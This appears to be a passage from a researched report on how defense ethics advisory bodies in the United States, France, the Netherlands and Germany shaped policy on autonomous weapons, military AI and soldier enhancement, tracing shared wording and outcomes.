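2. **Look for an exemption.** Some autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels are exempt, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people. So are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, as some electronic jammers do. An earlier approval also covers later versions, unless the software, mission, targets or surroundings have changed substantially.
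3. **Get approval before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within an intended time and area, and takes account of risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
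4. **Get approval before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research under secretary. The reviewers now look for results, including realistic tests, trained operators and a completed legal review. The developers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.
5. **Proceed or stop.** If the reviewers refuse, the department may not develop or field the weapon. In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

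Most of this procedure dates from 2012. Under the old directive, reviewers had to check five points before development and six before fielding. They now have to check seven at each stage. One of the three added points concerns risks to people and things that are not targets. The other two require reviewers to check, before development and again before fielding, that AI weapons are consistent with the AI Ethical Principles and the 2022 plan.

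The revised directive also lists the five principles in full and requires two senior officials to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". It adds a design rule that the technologies and data sources in these weapons must be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must be able to audit and explain them. The board had asked for "transparent and auditable" methods and data sources, and the department's lawyers had added the phrase "relevant personnel" in 2020. The 2012 directive has no similar rule, so the addition is the clearest sign that the board's advice reached binding weapons policy.

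Other changes in 2023 have no visible connection to the board, and some loosened the rules. The department extended the exemptions to weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. It also removed a sentence that barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing their communications link. However, a weapon designed to do this would now normally need a senior review as an autonomous weapon. The 2012 text also barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 text omits this bar but still requires legal reviews in a separate paragraph.

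The department played down the revision, saying that the core was unchanged and that it was responding to new technology, internal reorganization and a changed security environment, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) annotates the new text; Paul Scharre had led the group that drafted the original. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the department had turned a vague review into a usable procedure without imposing major new limits. They praised two practical improvements that the board had not recommended, a flow chart and a working group to help weapons programs through the process. The working group consists entirely of government employees and serving military personnel.

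It is also unclear whether the new checks have affected any weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not discuss individual systems. If every program qualifies for an exemption, the two checks on ethical principles have no effect, although the design rules still apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

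The board probably made more difference in areas that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover. The board noted in 2019 that the directive addresses autonomy in weapons, but not AI as such or AI unrelated to weapons. The directive also excludes cyber systems, and Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon decided against adding them in 2023 (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The AI Ethical Principles apply to both combat and non-combat systems, so they can cover an algorithm that recommends soldiers for promotion. The board discussed this use because an algorithm trained on biased historical data could treat some soldiers unfairly.

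### What matching texts can prove

The shared wording shows that officials worked from the board's document. They kept its five headings in the same order. They also kept, almost unchanged from 2019 to 2023, a phrase too distinctive for them to have written independently: "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation."

It is harder to establish where an idea began. The board took "appropriate levels of judgment" from the Pentagon's own 2012 directive, and the Pentagon adopted the phrase again in 2020. The board chose the word "traceable" to match principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had issued in May 2019 with American support. But the 2012 directive had already required weapons to give operators "traceable feedback". Comparing only the 2019 and 2020 texts would therefore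 give the board too much credit for these ideas.

The texts also cannot show what the Pentagon would have done without the board. The Pentagon would probably have adopted some principles anyway, because its AI strategy had promised them. They might have been vaguer, or they might have been much the same because many of the officials who advised the board would have helped write them.

The department's lawyers removed "outcomes", "avoid" and "human or automated" from the board's principles, which suggests that they expected someone to rely on the words later. If the department had wanted only the board's endorsement, it could have announced the list unchanged. The edits are consistent with the department having taken the principles seriously enough to limit what they might require.

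Even if Pentagon policy matched the board's recommendations exactly, that would not show whether programs had changed. Two teams could both report that their systems are "governable" when one had rebuilt its shutdown mechanism and the other had only filled in a form. Only test results, contracts or design records could show the difference.

### The 12 recommendations

The principles received most of the attention, but the Defense Innovation Board's 12 recommendations were more practical. Soon after the vote, Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* predicted that the Pentagon would carry out many of them. The board named a responsible office for each recommendation, but it did not set deadlines or budgets or ask the department to delay or cancel any system. The board's footnotes show that several recommendations built on existing work.

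In the table, "no clear result" means neither the 2020 announcement nor the 2023 directive records a result. Research offices may have funded relevant work without linking it to the board.

| Recommendation | Already under way in 2019 | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue the principles formally | The AI strategy had promised principles | Adoption in 2020, a memorandum in 2021 and the 2023 directive | Carried out |
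| 2. Create a senior AI steering committee | Unclear | An AI Executive Steering Group was at work by February 2020 | At least partly carried out, but perhaps not because of the board |
| 3. Develop AI engineering as a discipline | The department had long supported engineering practice | The 2020 principles dropped the reference to an engineering discipline | No clear result |
| 4. Expand AI training | The AI strategy had called for it | The workforce became one of six areas in the 2021 memorandum | Partly carried out |
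| 5. Study how AI affects deterrence and escalation | Unclear | The 2020 principles dropped the word "escalatory" | No clear result |
| 6. Fund research on making AI results reproducible | The department was funding related work on explainable AI | No specific program in the main policy texts | No clear result |
| 7. Define reliability benchmarks | The 2012 directive required reliability standards for autonomous weapons | The 2023 directive ordered minimum thresholds, but no comparison with human performance | Partly carried out |
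| 8. Improve testing of AI | The 2012 directive required testing of autonomous weapons | The 2023 directive added tests for AI and told the CDAO to issue guidance | Partly carried out |
| 9. Classify AI uses by risk | A 2014 National Academy of Sciences report had proposed a similar framework | The 2022 plan had officials report failures and ways of reducing risk | Partly carried out |
| 10. Check that the principles are put into practice | Congress had already required a review of AI governance | JAIC coordinated the work, and the 2022 plan added reporting duties | Partly carried out |
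| 11. Start a university research project on AI safety | The AI strategy had called for research on robust and secure AI | No specific project in the main policy texts | No clear result |
| 12. Hold an annual conference on AI safety | Unclear | No specific event in the main policy texts | No clear result |

It is difficult to tell whether the board deserves credit for the steering group. Nextgov reported in February 2020 that the group already had a subgroup working on how to apply the principles. The Pentagon may have created it in response to the board or may have had it all along, and officials would not name its members. Shanahan also hired an AI ethicist for JAIC, but the board had not recommended doing so.

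The department made the most visible progress on management. It issued principles, assigned officials, collected reports and set rules for tests. Four of the five recommendations with no clear result called for research or open discussion about how AI might fail or make a conflict worse. This could mean the Pentagon preferred advice that helped it field AI. However, directives are much easier to find than research grants, so the board may have influenced research more than these documents show.

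## French, Dutch and German advice on autonomous weapons

France had rejected fully autonomous weapons for years before the Comité d'éthique de la défense gave its opinion on them on 29 April 2021. The committee had more room to influence decisions about weapons with less autonomy, which armed forces were more likely to buy. Advisers in the Netherlands and Germany worked on similar questions under different arrangements. Dutch ministers are legally required to respond to their advisory councils, and the German forum dealt with a single aircraft program.

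### SALA and SALIA

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) classifies weapons mainly by whether a machine can go beyond the limits its commander set. A SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*) can change its own operating rules, especially its rules for attacking targets. It can then compute a decision to act without any commander having assessed the situation.

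A SALIA, or *système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, must stay within its limits. A commander first assesses the situation, then assigns the weapon tasks for a limited time and area, which can include identifying, classifying, intercepting and attacking targets. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders giving up their own duties to assess the situation and report on it.

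Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a valley for tanks for one hour, and the drone finds a tank and attacks it without further human approval. With the right safeguards, the drone could be a SALIA. If it found no tanks, rewrote its own orders and began searching for trucks in the next valley, it would be a SALA.

Under the usual broader definition, the drone is an autonomous weapon system in both cases, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The latest UN draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is closer to this definition. A French minister who rejects SALA is therefore not rejecting every weapon that picks its own targets. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a member of the committee, wrote in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (2021) that several existing weapons could count as SALIA, including the Israeli Harop and the Turkish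 Kargu-2, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

The committee excluded simple automatic devices, such as a naval mine that reacts to a passing warship, from both categories. It also excluded remotely operated weapons and software that only advises people, but it included cyber weapons that can kill, for example by disabling a hospital.

The members conceded a weakness in their distinction. A weapon that overstepped its limits might occasionally give an army an advantage, and a commander might then find this acceptable. They concluded that the boundary could not depend only on users' good behavior. It also needed technical or organizational safeguards, such as certification or a design that prevents the weapon from exceeding its limits. The distinction therefore depends partly on engineers and testers. It also leaves a gap, because a weapon that cannot rewrite its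 rules but has no safeguards fits neither definition.

### Four reasons to renounce SALA

The Comité d'éthique de la défense gave four grounds for renouncing SALA:

- **Chain of command.** French officers are responsible for the orders they give, and their subordinates must obey. A weapon that changes its own mission breaks this chain, and nobody can hold the weapon responsible because it is only a thing.
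- **Constitutional control of force.** Under the French constitution, the president and the government must be free to decide how to use the armed forces. If a weapon sets its own objectives, it uses force that they did not direct.
- **Humanitarian law.** The committee saw no assurance that a SALA would respect the law of war. It gave the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. The right response depends on the context and on small clues, which are very hard to program in advance.
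- **Military ethics.** French soldiers commit themselves to honor, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force. The committee feared that letting a machine open fire could cause a crisis of identity in the armed forces.

The arguments about command and the constitution apply however well the machine works, because even a perfectly accurate SALA would make choices that belong to officers and elected leaders. The humanitarian argument could weaken as technology improves, but it also applies to some SALIA. A drone that attacks people inside an approved area could encounter the same armed child. The committee answered that a commander would assess the situation beforehand and that strict conditions would apply. This answer is weaker the more the situation can change between the commander's assessment and the attack.

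The committee also expected moral acceptance of SALIA to vary with their use. It thought people might more easily accept a weapon that responds to an attack on French troops than one that carries out a targeted killing. But it did not propose banning any particular use on that basis.

### Conditions for SALIA

The committee grouped its conditions under five headings: command, risk control, legal compliance, knowledge, and trust. Many of its 25 recommendations are general, but several are specific enough to affect a weapon's design. Commanders must set an objective, limits in time and space, and rules for using force for each mission. Only the chain of command may change the objective or cancel the mission. Commanders must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation. One SALIA may not give another a mission outside the original limits without commanders' approval.

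The Comité d'éthique de la défense also made recommendations about procurement. It wanted officials to have a method for analyzing risk from the moment they first describe a military need, and to apply it to off-the-shelf products too. It asked for a map of who is responsible for what, and for clear procedures to qualify critical functions, which means showing that they work well enough for service. It also recommended emergency shutdown mechanisms where appropriate but, like the American board, did not insist on them for every system.

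A weapon that keeps learning during a mission may behave in ways its testers never saw. The committee also asked the ministry to define when a weapon may learn during a mission and use what it learns to compute new tasks.

The committee chose not to examine individual weapons, and it set no deadlines. Officials could adopt its categories immediately, but they had to work out what each recommendation meant for a particular missile or drone.

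### What France had already decided

According to Jeangène Vilmer, France had publicly renounced the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2013. President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that he was "categorically opposed" to them. In April 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised that the Terminator would not march in the parade on 14 July, France's national day. The committee cited her speech and said the government's decision was incontestably sound.

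Much of the committee's reasoning had also appeared in a report published nine months earlier by two members of the lower house of parliament, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde. *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2020) followed nearly seven months of work and about thirty hearings. The two deputies wrote that armies wanted "neither Rambo nor Terminator", meaning that no commander wants a soldier or a machine that ignores orders. They found that fully autonomous weapons had no operational value and did not yet exist. They also warned that the debate should not hold back French work on military AI, and the committee likewise urged France to continue its research.

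Jeangène Vilmer, who directed IRSEM, told the deputies that the real break would come when a weapon could adapt to a changing environment. He then helped write the committee's opinion, so similar arguments in the two documents are weak evidence that either group influenced the other.

The committee was more permissive than de Ganay and Gouttefarde on one point, because it allowed commanders to assign the attack itself to a SALIA, within set limits. De Ganay and Gouttefarde thought that a commander could delegate part of a mission to a machine but should never entrust the decision to fire to an autonomous system. They would at most let a commander switch an armed robot to a semi-automatic mode.

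The government had renounced the use of SALA, and the committee wanted France to refuse to make or export them as well. According to ActuIA, the ministry replied that the conclusions confirmed positions France had held for several years and that it would neither develop nor use fully autonomous lethal weapons. The reply did not mention exports.

Jeangène Vilmer admitted that the opinion contained "nothing radically new" for people who followed the debate closely. He also addressed the suspicion that France had rejected a weapon nobody wanted in order to legitimize the weapons it did want. He called this concern legitimate, but replied that the members had intended only to make the discussion more rigorous, and that a SALIA would be acceptable only if it met certain criteria.

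His answer is credible about what the members intended, but a ministry can use advice for purposes they did not share. France gave up little by renouncing SALA, since its own deputies saw no military use for them. The conditions for SALIA could restrict it much more, because they might slow a program or rule out a useful function. If the ministry had adopted the category but ignored the conditions, the charge of legitimation would be strong.

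### The committee's wording in UN talks

The best evidence of influence comes from diplomacy. States discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2021, five months after the opinion, French diplomats submitted *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* to this group. They wrote that French guidance was "built upon the recommendations" of the committee.

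The table compares the committee's main points with what France had said before and with the UN paper.

| Point | France before the opinion | Committee, April 2021 | UN paper, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapon | Can set or alter the terms of its mission without human approval, and kill without any human supervision | Can change its own rules beyond set limits, and decide to act although no commander has assessed the situation | Can set its own objectives, or alter its program or mission without human approval |
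| What to refuse | Use | Use, manufacture and export | Development, acquisition and use |
| Weapons with less autonomy | A warning not to confuse SALA with remotely operated, automated or AI-assisted systems | A separate category, SALIA, allowed under conditions | A separate "partially autonomous" category, which states should regulate |
| Safeguards | Not part of the definition | Part of the definition of a SALIA | A measure that states should adopt |

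The diplomats stayed close to France's August 2019 UN position on fully autonomous weapons, but used the committee's text on partially autonomous weapons almost word for word. In both documents, commanders assign tasks "after assessing the situation and under their responsibility", and the functions of identification, classification, interception and engagement follow in that order.

The diplomats also used the committee's three examples of minor functions that raise no particular ethical problem, in the same order: altitude hold, observation and camouflage. They called for safeguards against the "relinquishment of human prerogatives", a phrase too unusual for the match to be a coincidence. Together with the explicit credit, these matches leave little doubt that officials worked from the opinion.

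But the diplomats took the safeguards out of the definition. For the committee, a weapon without them is not a SALIA and so falls outside the permitted category. The UN paper would still class such a weapon as partially autonomous, and the state that owned it would be expected to add the missing safeguards. This is easier to negotiate, since other countries can accept the category before agreeing on the safeguards, but it removes a condition that the committee thought essential.

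France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024) kept the French advisory committee's two categories and three examples of minor functions. The attached proposal, which France made with Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway, uses the committee's wording to describe how commanders assign tasks. The seven countries defined autonomous weapons more broadly than the committee had, as systems that identify, select, track and attack targets without further human intervention, and then divided this larger group in two.

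France also changed its position on a treaty, but the committee's role in that change is doubtful. In an answer that the Assemblée nationale published during the 2017–2022 legislature, the government opposed immediately opening talks on a treaty to ban "killer robots". In a later answer, also published there, it supported a legally binding protocol under which states would renounce fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. None of the committee's 25 recommendations had called for a treaty. The committee probably supplied terms for the new policy, while the decision to seek a binding agreement came from elsewhere.

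The ban France proposed was also narrow. It covered weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which France (2024) described as systems that act "without any form of human subordination". Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the practical limits would have to come from the rules for partially autonomous weapons.

States have not agreed on either part. The convention's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate an agreement, as Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026) explained before the meeting. Under pressure from Russia, they agreed only to prepare a text by 2028, and its rules may be optional, according to Loupia's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* (2026).

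### Little sign of a binding rule in France

The diplomatic papers show that the ministry adopted the committee's wording. This is the lowest of the four levels of influence. No published ministry instruction or weapons requirement is known to cite the opinion. Secret ones may exist, but an order telling all procurement staff to distinguish between SALA and SALIA would be hard to keep entirely secret.

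Even if a French program had a requirement that matched the committee's advice, it would be difficult to credit the committee with it. For example, France, Germany and Spain have been planning a Future Combat Air System in which drones called remote carriers would accompany a crewed fighter. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the ministry's innovation agency, told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that these drones could reassign targets with the pilot's authorization. The deputies published this in July 2020, before the committee issued its opinion, so the opinion cannot have prompted that human check. A rule that one drone may not give another a mission beyond the original limits would be better evidence of the committee's influence, because it is a more distinctive part of the committee's advice.

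Legislators still use the opinion. Pierre Pribetich, a deputy who wants a binding treaty, cited it to explain the French approach in *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)* (2026), a report for the Assemblée nationale's committee on European affairs. But he found the dividing line too formal and easy to get around, because states that agree on a threshold have a reason to build weapons just below it that they can quickly make more autonomous in wartime. He preferred to ask whether human control is real and whether someone can identify the person exercising it.

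The committee had anticipated part of this objection when it asked for technical safeguards. These would help most if they were built into the hardware or were otherwise hard to remove. If they were only a software setting, an army could comply in peacetime and change it when war began.

Pribetich also described SALIA more strictly than the committee had, saying that the final decision to attack remains with a human. The committee allowed a commander to assign the attack to the weapon in advance, which may leave nobody to approve the particular target. Two French officials could therefore both support SALIA but disagree about whether a drone may fire without a human approving its target.

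*Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a report from the French business school EGE, describes the French position as "consolidated" by the opinion. That description fits the public evidence. The committee justified an existing refusal more fully and gave officials a name and a definition for the weapons France would accept.

### Digital equipment and AI

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's next opinion on technology, *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022), covered soldiers' digital tools, including their private phones and watches. It set out five principles and 17 recommendations. Many concerned security training or privacy, but some dealt with problems that also arise with AI.

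Live data lets a general watch a small unit and give it orders directly, so the committee asked senior officers to weigh the value of intervening one or two levels below them. It wanted soldiers to train with failing equipment. It also recommended checking whether digital systems make people less watchful or more detached from their actions.

In its most unusual recommendation, the committee asked commanders to decide how much human error they would accept when soldiers trust their own judgment over a system's result. A soldier who expects punishment for every wrong override will probably follow the machine, even when it looks mistaken. If the armed forces issued an instruction setting such a tolerance, the committee would have a strong claim to credit for it.

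The committee's opinion on AI, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, followed in 2025, after the ministry had made several of its main decisions. According to the opinion, the ministry began its defense AI strategy in 2019, and the minister expanded it in an instruction of 18 January 2024. On 1 May 2024 the ministry created the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD), an agency meant to give it control of its own AI technology. The committee was not responsible for the strategy or the agency, but its advice came early enough to affect how AMIAD tests and buys systems.

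Its nine principles and 12 recommendations are partly about such work. The committee wanted developers to define the uses of each AI system and test it for those uses, with the strictness of the tests depending on the benefits and risks. It recommended studying how people use the systems in real operating conditions, including when equipment is damaged. It also wanted soldiers to learn to notice when an AI tool has gone wrong, and to keep the skills to fight without it.

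The committee also gave commanders considerable freedom. It made the human role depend on circumstances, such as whether the surroundings are hostile, and recommended systems whose level of automation commanders can adjust. A ship's crew could then switch to a faster defensive mode during a missile attack, but an army could also reduce human involvement just when mistakes are most likely. The safety of such systems therefore depends on rules about who may change the level of automation and when.

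The committee repeated some advice in all three opinions. In 2021 and 2022, it asked the ministry to define methods of legal review that suited the new technology. In the AI opinion, it asked for suitable methods to be "applied". The ministry might have developed methods in the meantime, or the committee might just have worded the same request differently. In all three opinions, the committee also asked for reports from operational experience and for clear chains of responsibility. Each opinion covered a different technology, so the repetition does not prove that officials had ignored the earlier advice. But the committee did not mention a completed reform in its list of recommendations, which would have been a natural place to build on one.

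Shared wording is weaker evidence of the committee's influence here than it was for the 2021 opinion. *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, France's submission to the UN on military AI, opens with the same two-sentence definition of AI that the committee used. Someone clearly reused a text, but the committee may have taken the definition from officials instead of supplying it to them.

### Dutch councils and the duty to reply

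In the Netherlands, ministers must tell parliament what they think of formal advice from a statutory council, normally within three months. This makes the government's initial response much easier to trace than in France, where the minister decides whether to publish an opinion at all. Two Dutch councils, one on international affairs and one on international law, jointly advised the government on autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2021.

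In 2015 the councils described an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human has decided to deploy it, selects and attacks targets fitting preset criteria, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. They argued that people could keep meaningful control through the "wider loop" of decisions made before launch, such as the choice of target, weapon and area. They advised against a moratorium and suggested revisiting the question in five years.

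The Dutch government largely agreed with the councils' advice in its reply of March 2016, and in 2017 it presented their definition as its own in the UN talks. This is clear evidence that the councils influenced the government's wording, but weaker evidence that they changed its mind, since the advice left the Netherlands free to develop most of the weapons it might want.

The second report led to a firmer Dutch position. The councils recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones, and the government adopted this approach in 2022. By then other European governments were using the same division. The Netherlands joined France, Germany and four other countries in a UN paper that year, which France later cited as guidance on the two-part approach. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists the Netherlands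 as one of 11 countries behind a 2025 paper on the "human element". The Dutch councils and the French committee advised their governments separately, but the governments then negotiated a common text, so it is difficult to say whose advice mattered more.

Ministers' duty to reply did not lead weapons programs to apply the advice. In their replies, Dutch ministers discussed policy and diplomacy but did not order a change to any particular weapon. A minister can fulfill this duty by agreeing with the councils in a letter, without anyone having to show parliament a revised requirement or a new test.

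### A forum for one aircraft

The German forum worked more directly with engineers than the other bodies did. In 2019 the aircraft maker Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defense research institute, set up a forum on the responsible use of new technologies in the Future Combat Air System. It brought engineers together with officials and academics. Unlike the other bodies, it had a contractor as a co-founder, and Airbus had an obvious interest in public support for the aircraft.

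Its timing was unusually good because the companies were still studying basic concepts. Airbus staff applied a checklist for trustworthy AI, written by experts for the European Commission, to planned functions such as identifying targets. They then had to ask how a pilot would understand and correct a particular AI tool, a more concrete question than most ethical principles raise. Participants also worked on trial software to explore how people could control such functions.

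A demonstrator can influence design if engineers carry its features into the real system, but it is not a requirement, and the companies could set it aside if it added cost or delayed the pilot. The partners do not publish the specifications that would show whether the forum changed the aircraft.

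## Advice on enhancing soldiers

The Comité d'éthique de la défense wrote an opinion on enhancing soldiers before it advised on autonomous weapons. Parly requested the opinion when she launched the committee in January 2020, received it in September and published it on 4 December. The English text, the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020), contains 13 principles and 17 guidelines on enhancement, which the committee called "augmentation".

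Advisers on enhancement work in a field where researchers normally need a research ethics committee's approval before they experiment on people. Developers of autonomous weapons face no equivalent check by independent ethics reviewers.

### What counts as enhancement

The Defence Ethics Committee defined enhancement as the use of drugs, implants, surgery and other invasive methods, which cross the "body barrier", to raise a soldier's physical, mental or perceptual abilities. This definition covers both a brain implant for controlling a drone and a slow-release caffeine pill. It excludes strap-on exoskeletons, however much strength they add, as well as virtual reality headsets and physical training. The committee also included vaccines and malaria pills, which prevent illness but do not raise performance beyond the normal range, so its definition is broader than the usual one on this point.

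Jeangène Vilmer, the committee member who later explained its opinion on weapons, defended excluding exoskeletons in an interview with Philosophie Magazine (2021). He thought they raised no particular ethical problem for now, but could if engineers connected them to other enhancements.

The committee excluded medical repair too, though it asked for special attention to soldiers who return from treatment stronger than their colleagues. Repair and enhancement can be hard to tell apart. In July 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced annual testosterone checks for service members from age 30. Those with a deficiency could receive hormone treatment, which the department presented as a way to improve their ability to fight, according to RTL's *Pour "tenir au combat", l’armée américaine va mesurer le taux de testostérone* (2026). Under the French definition, treating a deficiency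 is repair and raising a healthy soldier's hormone level is enhancement, so the classification depends on where doctors set the threshold for a deficiency.

According to the committee's appendix, French forces in 2020 already had seven of the 16 enhancements it lists, all of them vaccines, drugs or other substances, such as products that reduce fatigue. They had none of the six types of implant on the list.

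### Red lines and conditions

The Defence Ethics Committee would forbid any enhancement that:

- weakens a soldier's controlled use of force or sense of humanity, or violates human dignity;
- affects the free will a soldier needs when deciding whether to fire;
- could lead a soldier to break disciplinary duties;
- relies on genetic modification or eugenics;
- endangers a soldier's place in society or return to civilian life;
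- has effects that nobody has researched first.

The first prohibition would cover a drug that removes fear, compassion or doubt. A soldier who took it might no longer judge whether an attack was proportionate or notice that an order was unlawful. The committee illustrated the danger to civilian life with an imagined amputee whose permanent artificial arm is also a weapon. It allowed no emergency exception to the last rule and rejected the argument that soldiers accept the risk of death anyway.

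The rule on free will is harder to apply. A stimulant changes how the brain works, but it might help an exhausted pilot decide more freely. The committee offered no test for telling the two effects apart.

The committee accepted enhancements that cross none of these lines, but it set conditions. Commanders must weigh the benefits against the risks and consider alternatives, such as night-vision goggles instead of eye surgery. Military doctors must assess side effects, including addiction, and support the soldier throughout. The ministry should always try to make enhancements reversible, although the committee did not require this in every case. Some soldiers may need a transition period and psychological support before they return to civilian life.

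Consent is normally required, but the committee allowed justified exceptions if the ministry formally defined them. It contrasted compulsory vaccines with stimulants, which soldiers may refuse. During France's 2011 air campaign in Libya, 37% of the pilots did not take slow-release caffeine, even though they flew at night. The committee inferred that a refusal would not endanger a mission. Commanders who override consent must still tell soldiers about the risks and record that they did so.

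The committee also advised giving soldiers who do the same job in a unit the same enhancements, unless they are medically unfit, to protect cohesion. This makes refusal more difficult, because a soldier who refuses would be the exception in the group. The committee called this danger "implicit coercion", but it left commanders to reconcile cohesion with the freedom to refuse case by case.

Much of the opinion built on rules that France already had. The table separates those rules from what the committee added.

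| Subject | Existing basis | What the committee added |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The Civil Code and military doctors' code of ethics | Formally defined exceptions, with information about risks in every case |
| Genetic modification | A ban in the Civil Code | A statement that military service justifies no exception |
| Legal review | A 2019 instruction on new weapons and methods of warfare | A check at the start of each enhancement project on whether it needs a review |
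| Health | A duty in the Defense Code to protect soldiers | A list of risks to assess, including addiction and problems in civilian life |
| Reversibility | Commanders' general duty to protect soldiers | An aim to make every enhancement reversible |
| Trials on people | The ministry's own research ethics committee | Support for using that committee |

An order to test every new stimulant for addiction and for problems after discharge would be much better evidence that officials had followed the opinion than a refusal by the ministry to modify soldiers' genes. The Civil Code already forbids such modification.

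### What the ministry did next

Parly, the minister, gave the clearest response on the day of publication. In a speech published by the Ministère des Armées, she said that invasive enhancements were not on the French forces' agenda, and that none existed in the forces apart from caffeine and vaccination. The committee's list also included painkillers and malaria drugs. Parly then named the recommendations that would guide the ministry: consent as the norm, reversibility, and protection of soldiers' health.

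The committee wanted commanders to compare each enhancement with the alternatives. Parly went further and promised that the ministry would always look for a non-invasive alternative, such as a chip in a uniform instead of one under the skin. She summed this up as yes to Iron Man's armor and no to Spider-Man's genetic mutation.

The speech shows that the opinion affected the ministry's wording. This required little of the ministry, because Parly did not announce that any project would stop or change. She mentioned two that were under way, a vibrating belt that lets soldiers communicate in the dark and a radar that detects people through walls. Neither device crosses the body barrier, so the opinion did not apply to them. She also said that the committee's work must not slow research.

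The opinion probably influenced what the committee studied next. The opinion had left soldiers' digital environment for possible later study. On 18 January 2021, six weeks after publication, Parly asked for an opinion on that subject, according to the Comité d'éthique de la défense.

Research on enhancement has continued, but it is unclear whether the opinion affected it. The French national research agency (ANR) runs a program that the ministry's innovation agency pays for entirely. ANR's *Accompagnement spécifique des travaux d’intérêt Défense* (2025) invited proposals to increase the "augmented" soldier's motor, perceptual and cognitive functions, with up to €400,000 for each project. Applicants had to follow ANR's general ethics policy, a requirement that does not mention the committee's red lines. The call is consistent with the committee's view that research should remain open. Showing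 that the opinion changed the funding would require finding a difference between this call and those from before 2020.

No public instruction appears to put the opinion into effect, and the ministry is not known to have approved, changed or dropped any project because of it. An unpublished medical order could exist, but the ministry could have published general rules on consent and follow-up without revealing military secrets.

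Most of the other traces of the opinion are discussions of it. Deputies questioned Pêcheur, the committee's president, five days after publication, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2020). At another hearing five years later, the deputy José Gonzalez said that today's augmented soldier is above all one whose mental abilities AI multiplies. He asked whether the committee had identified cognitive red lines beyond which humans no longer control the decision, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. Gonzalez was applying the idea of an enhanced soldier to the kind of equipment that the 2020 opinion had excluded.

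Pêcheur's remarks at that hearing show that the ministry can track progress on its reforms. He also chairs the group that monitors its plan against sexual violence, and told deputies that the ministry had carried out 45 of the plan's 52 measures by April 2025. In his opening statement, he gave no such count for the ethics committee's recommendations. The Haut Comité d'évaluation de la condition militaire, which he once led, advises on soldiers' living and working conditions and publishes the status of its past recommendations along with the ministry's replies. The ethics committee appears to have no similar public record.

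### Permission or restraint

The opinion made the program look approved to some readers, even though it contained six prohibitions and the committee had no power to grant permission. CNN's *French army gets ethical go-ahead for bionic soldiers* (2020) reported that the French forces now had "permission" to develop augmented soldiers. The forces were already using several of the substances the committee discussed.

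*Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré* (Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos, 2021), by two philosophers and a professor of medicine, argued that changing a combatant's human characteristics is unjustifiable and criticized the committee for siding with research. The opinion gives this criticism some support, since the committee assumed that France must not fall behind other armed forces, treated enhancement as acceptable in principle, and did not seriously consider giving it up altogether.

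French defense circles had been interested in soldier enhancement for years. According to the Gendarmerie nationale, defense institutions ran a series of discussions on it in 2009 and 2010, and the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy held a symposium on the augmented soldier in 2015. The academy's research center later supplied the examples in the committee's appendix. The subject was therefore already on the ministry's agenda, and the committee's contribution was a set of limits the minister could endorse in public.

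### DARPA's project advisers

The French committee chose not to judge individual enhancements. In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has attached specialists in ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) to some of its research programs. These specialists can discuss a particular device with the scientists building it.

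The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the ethical, legal and societal issues (ELSI) in military research and suggested that lessons from civilian technology may need to be adapted for military use. Stefanie Tompkins, then DARPA's director, reported a recommendation to involve ELSI experts throughout a neurotechnology program, according to the research firm NSI. Advisers who join while scientists are still choosing volunteers can affect who takes the risk, instead of only commenting after the trial.

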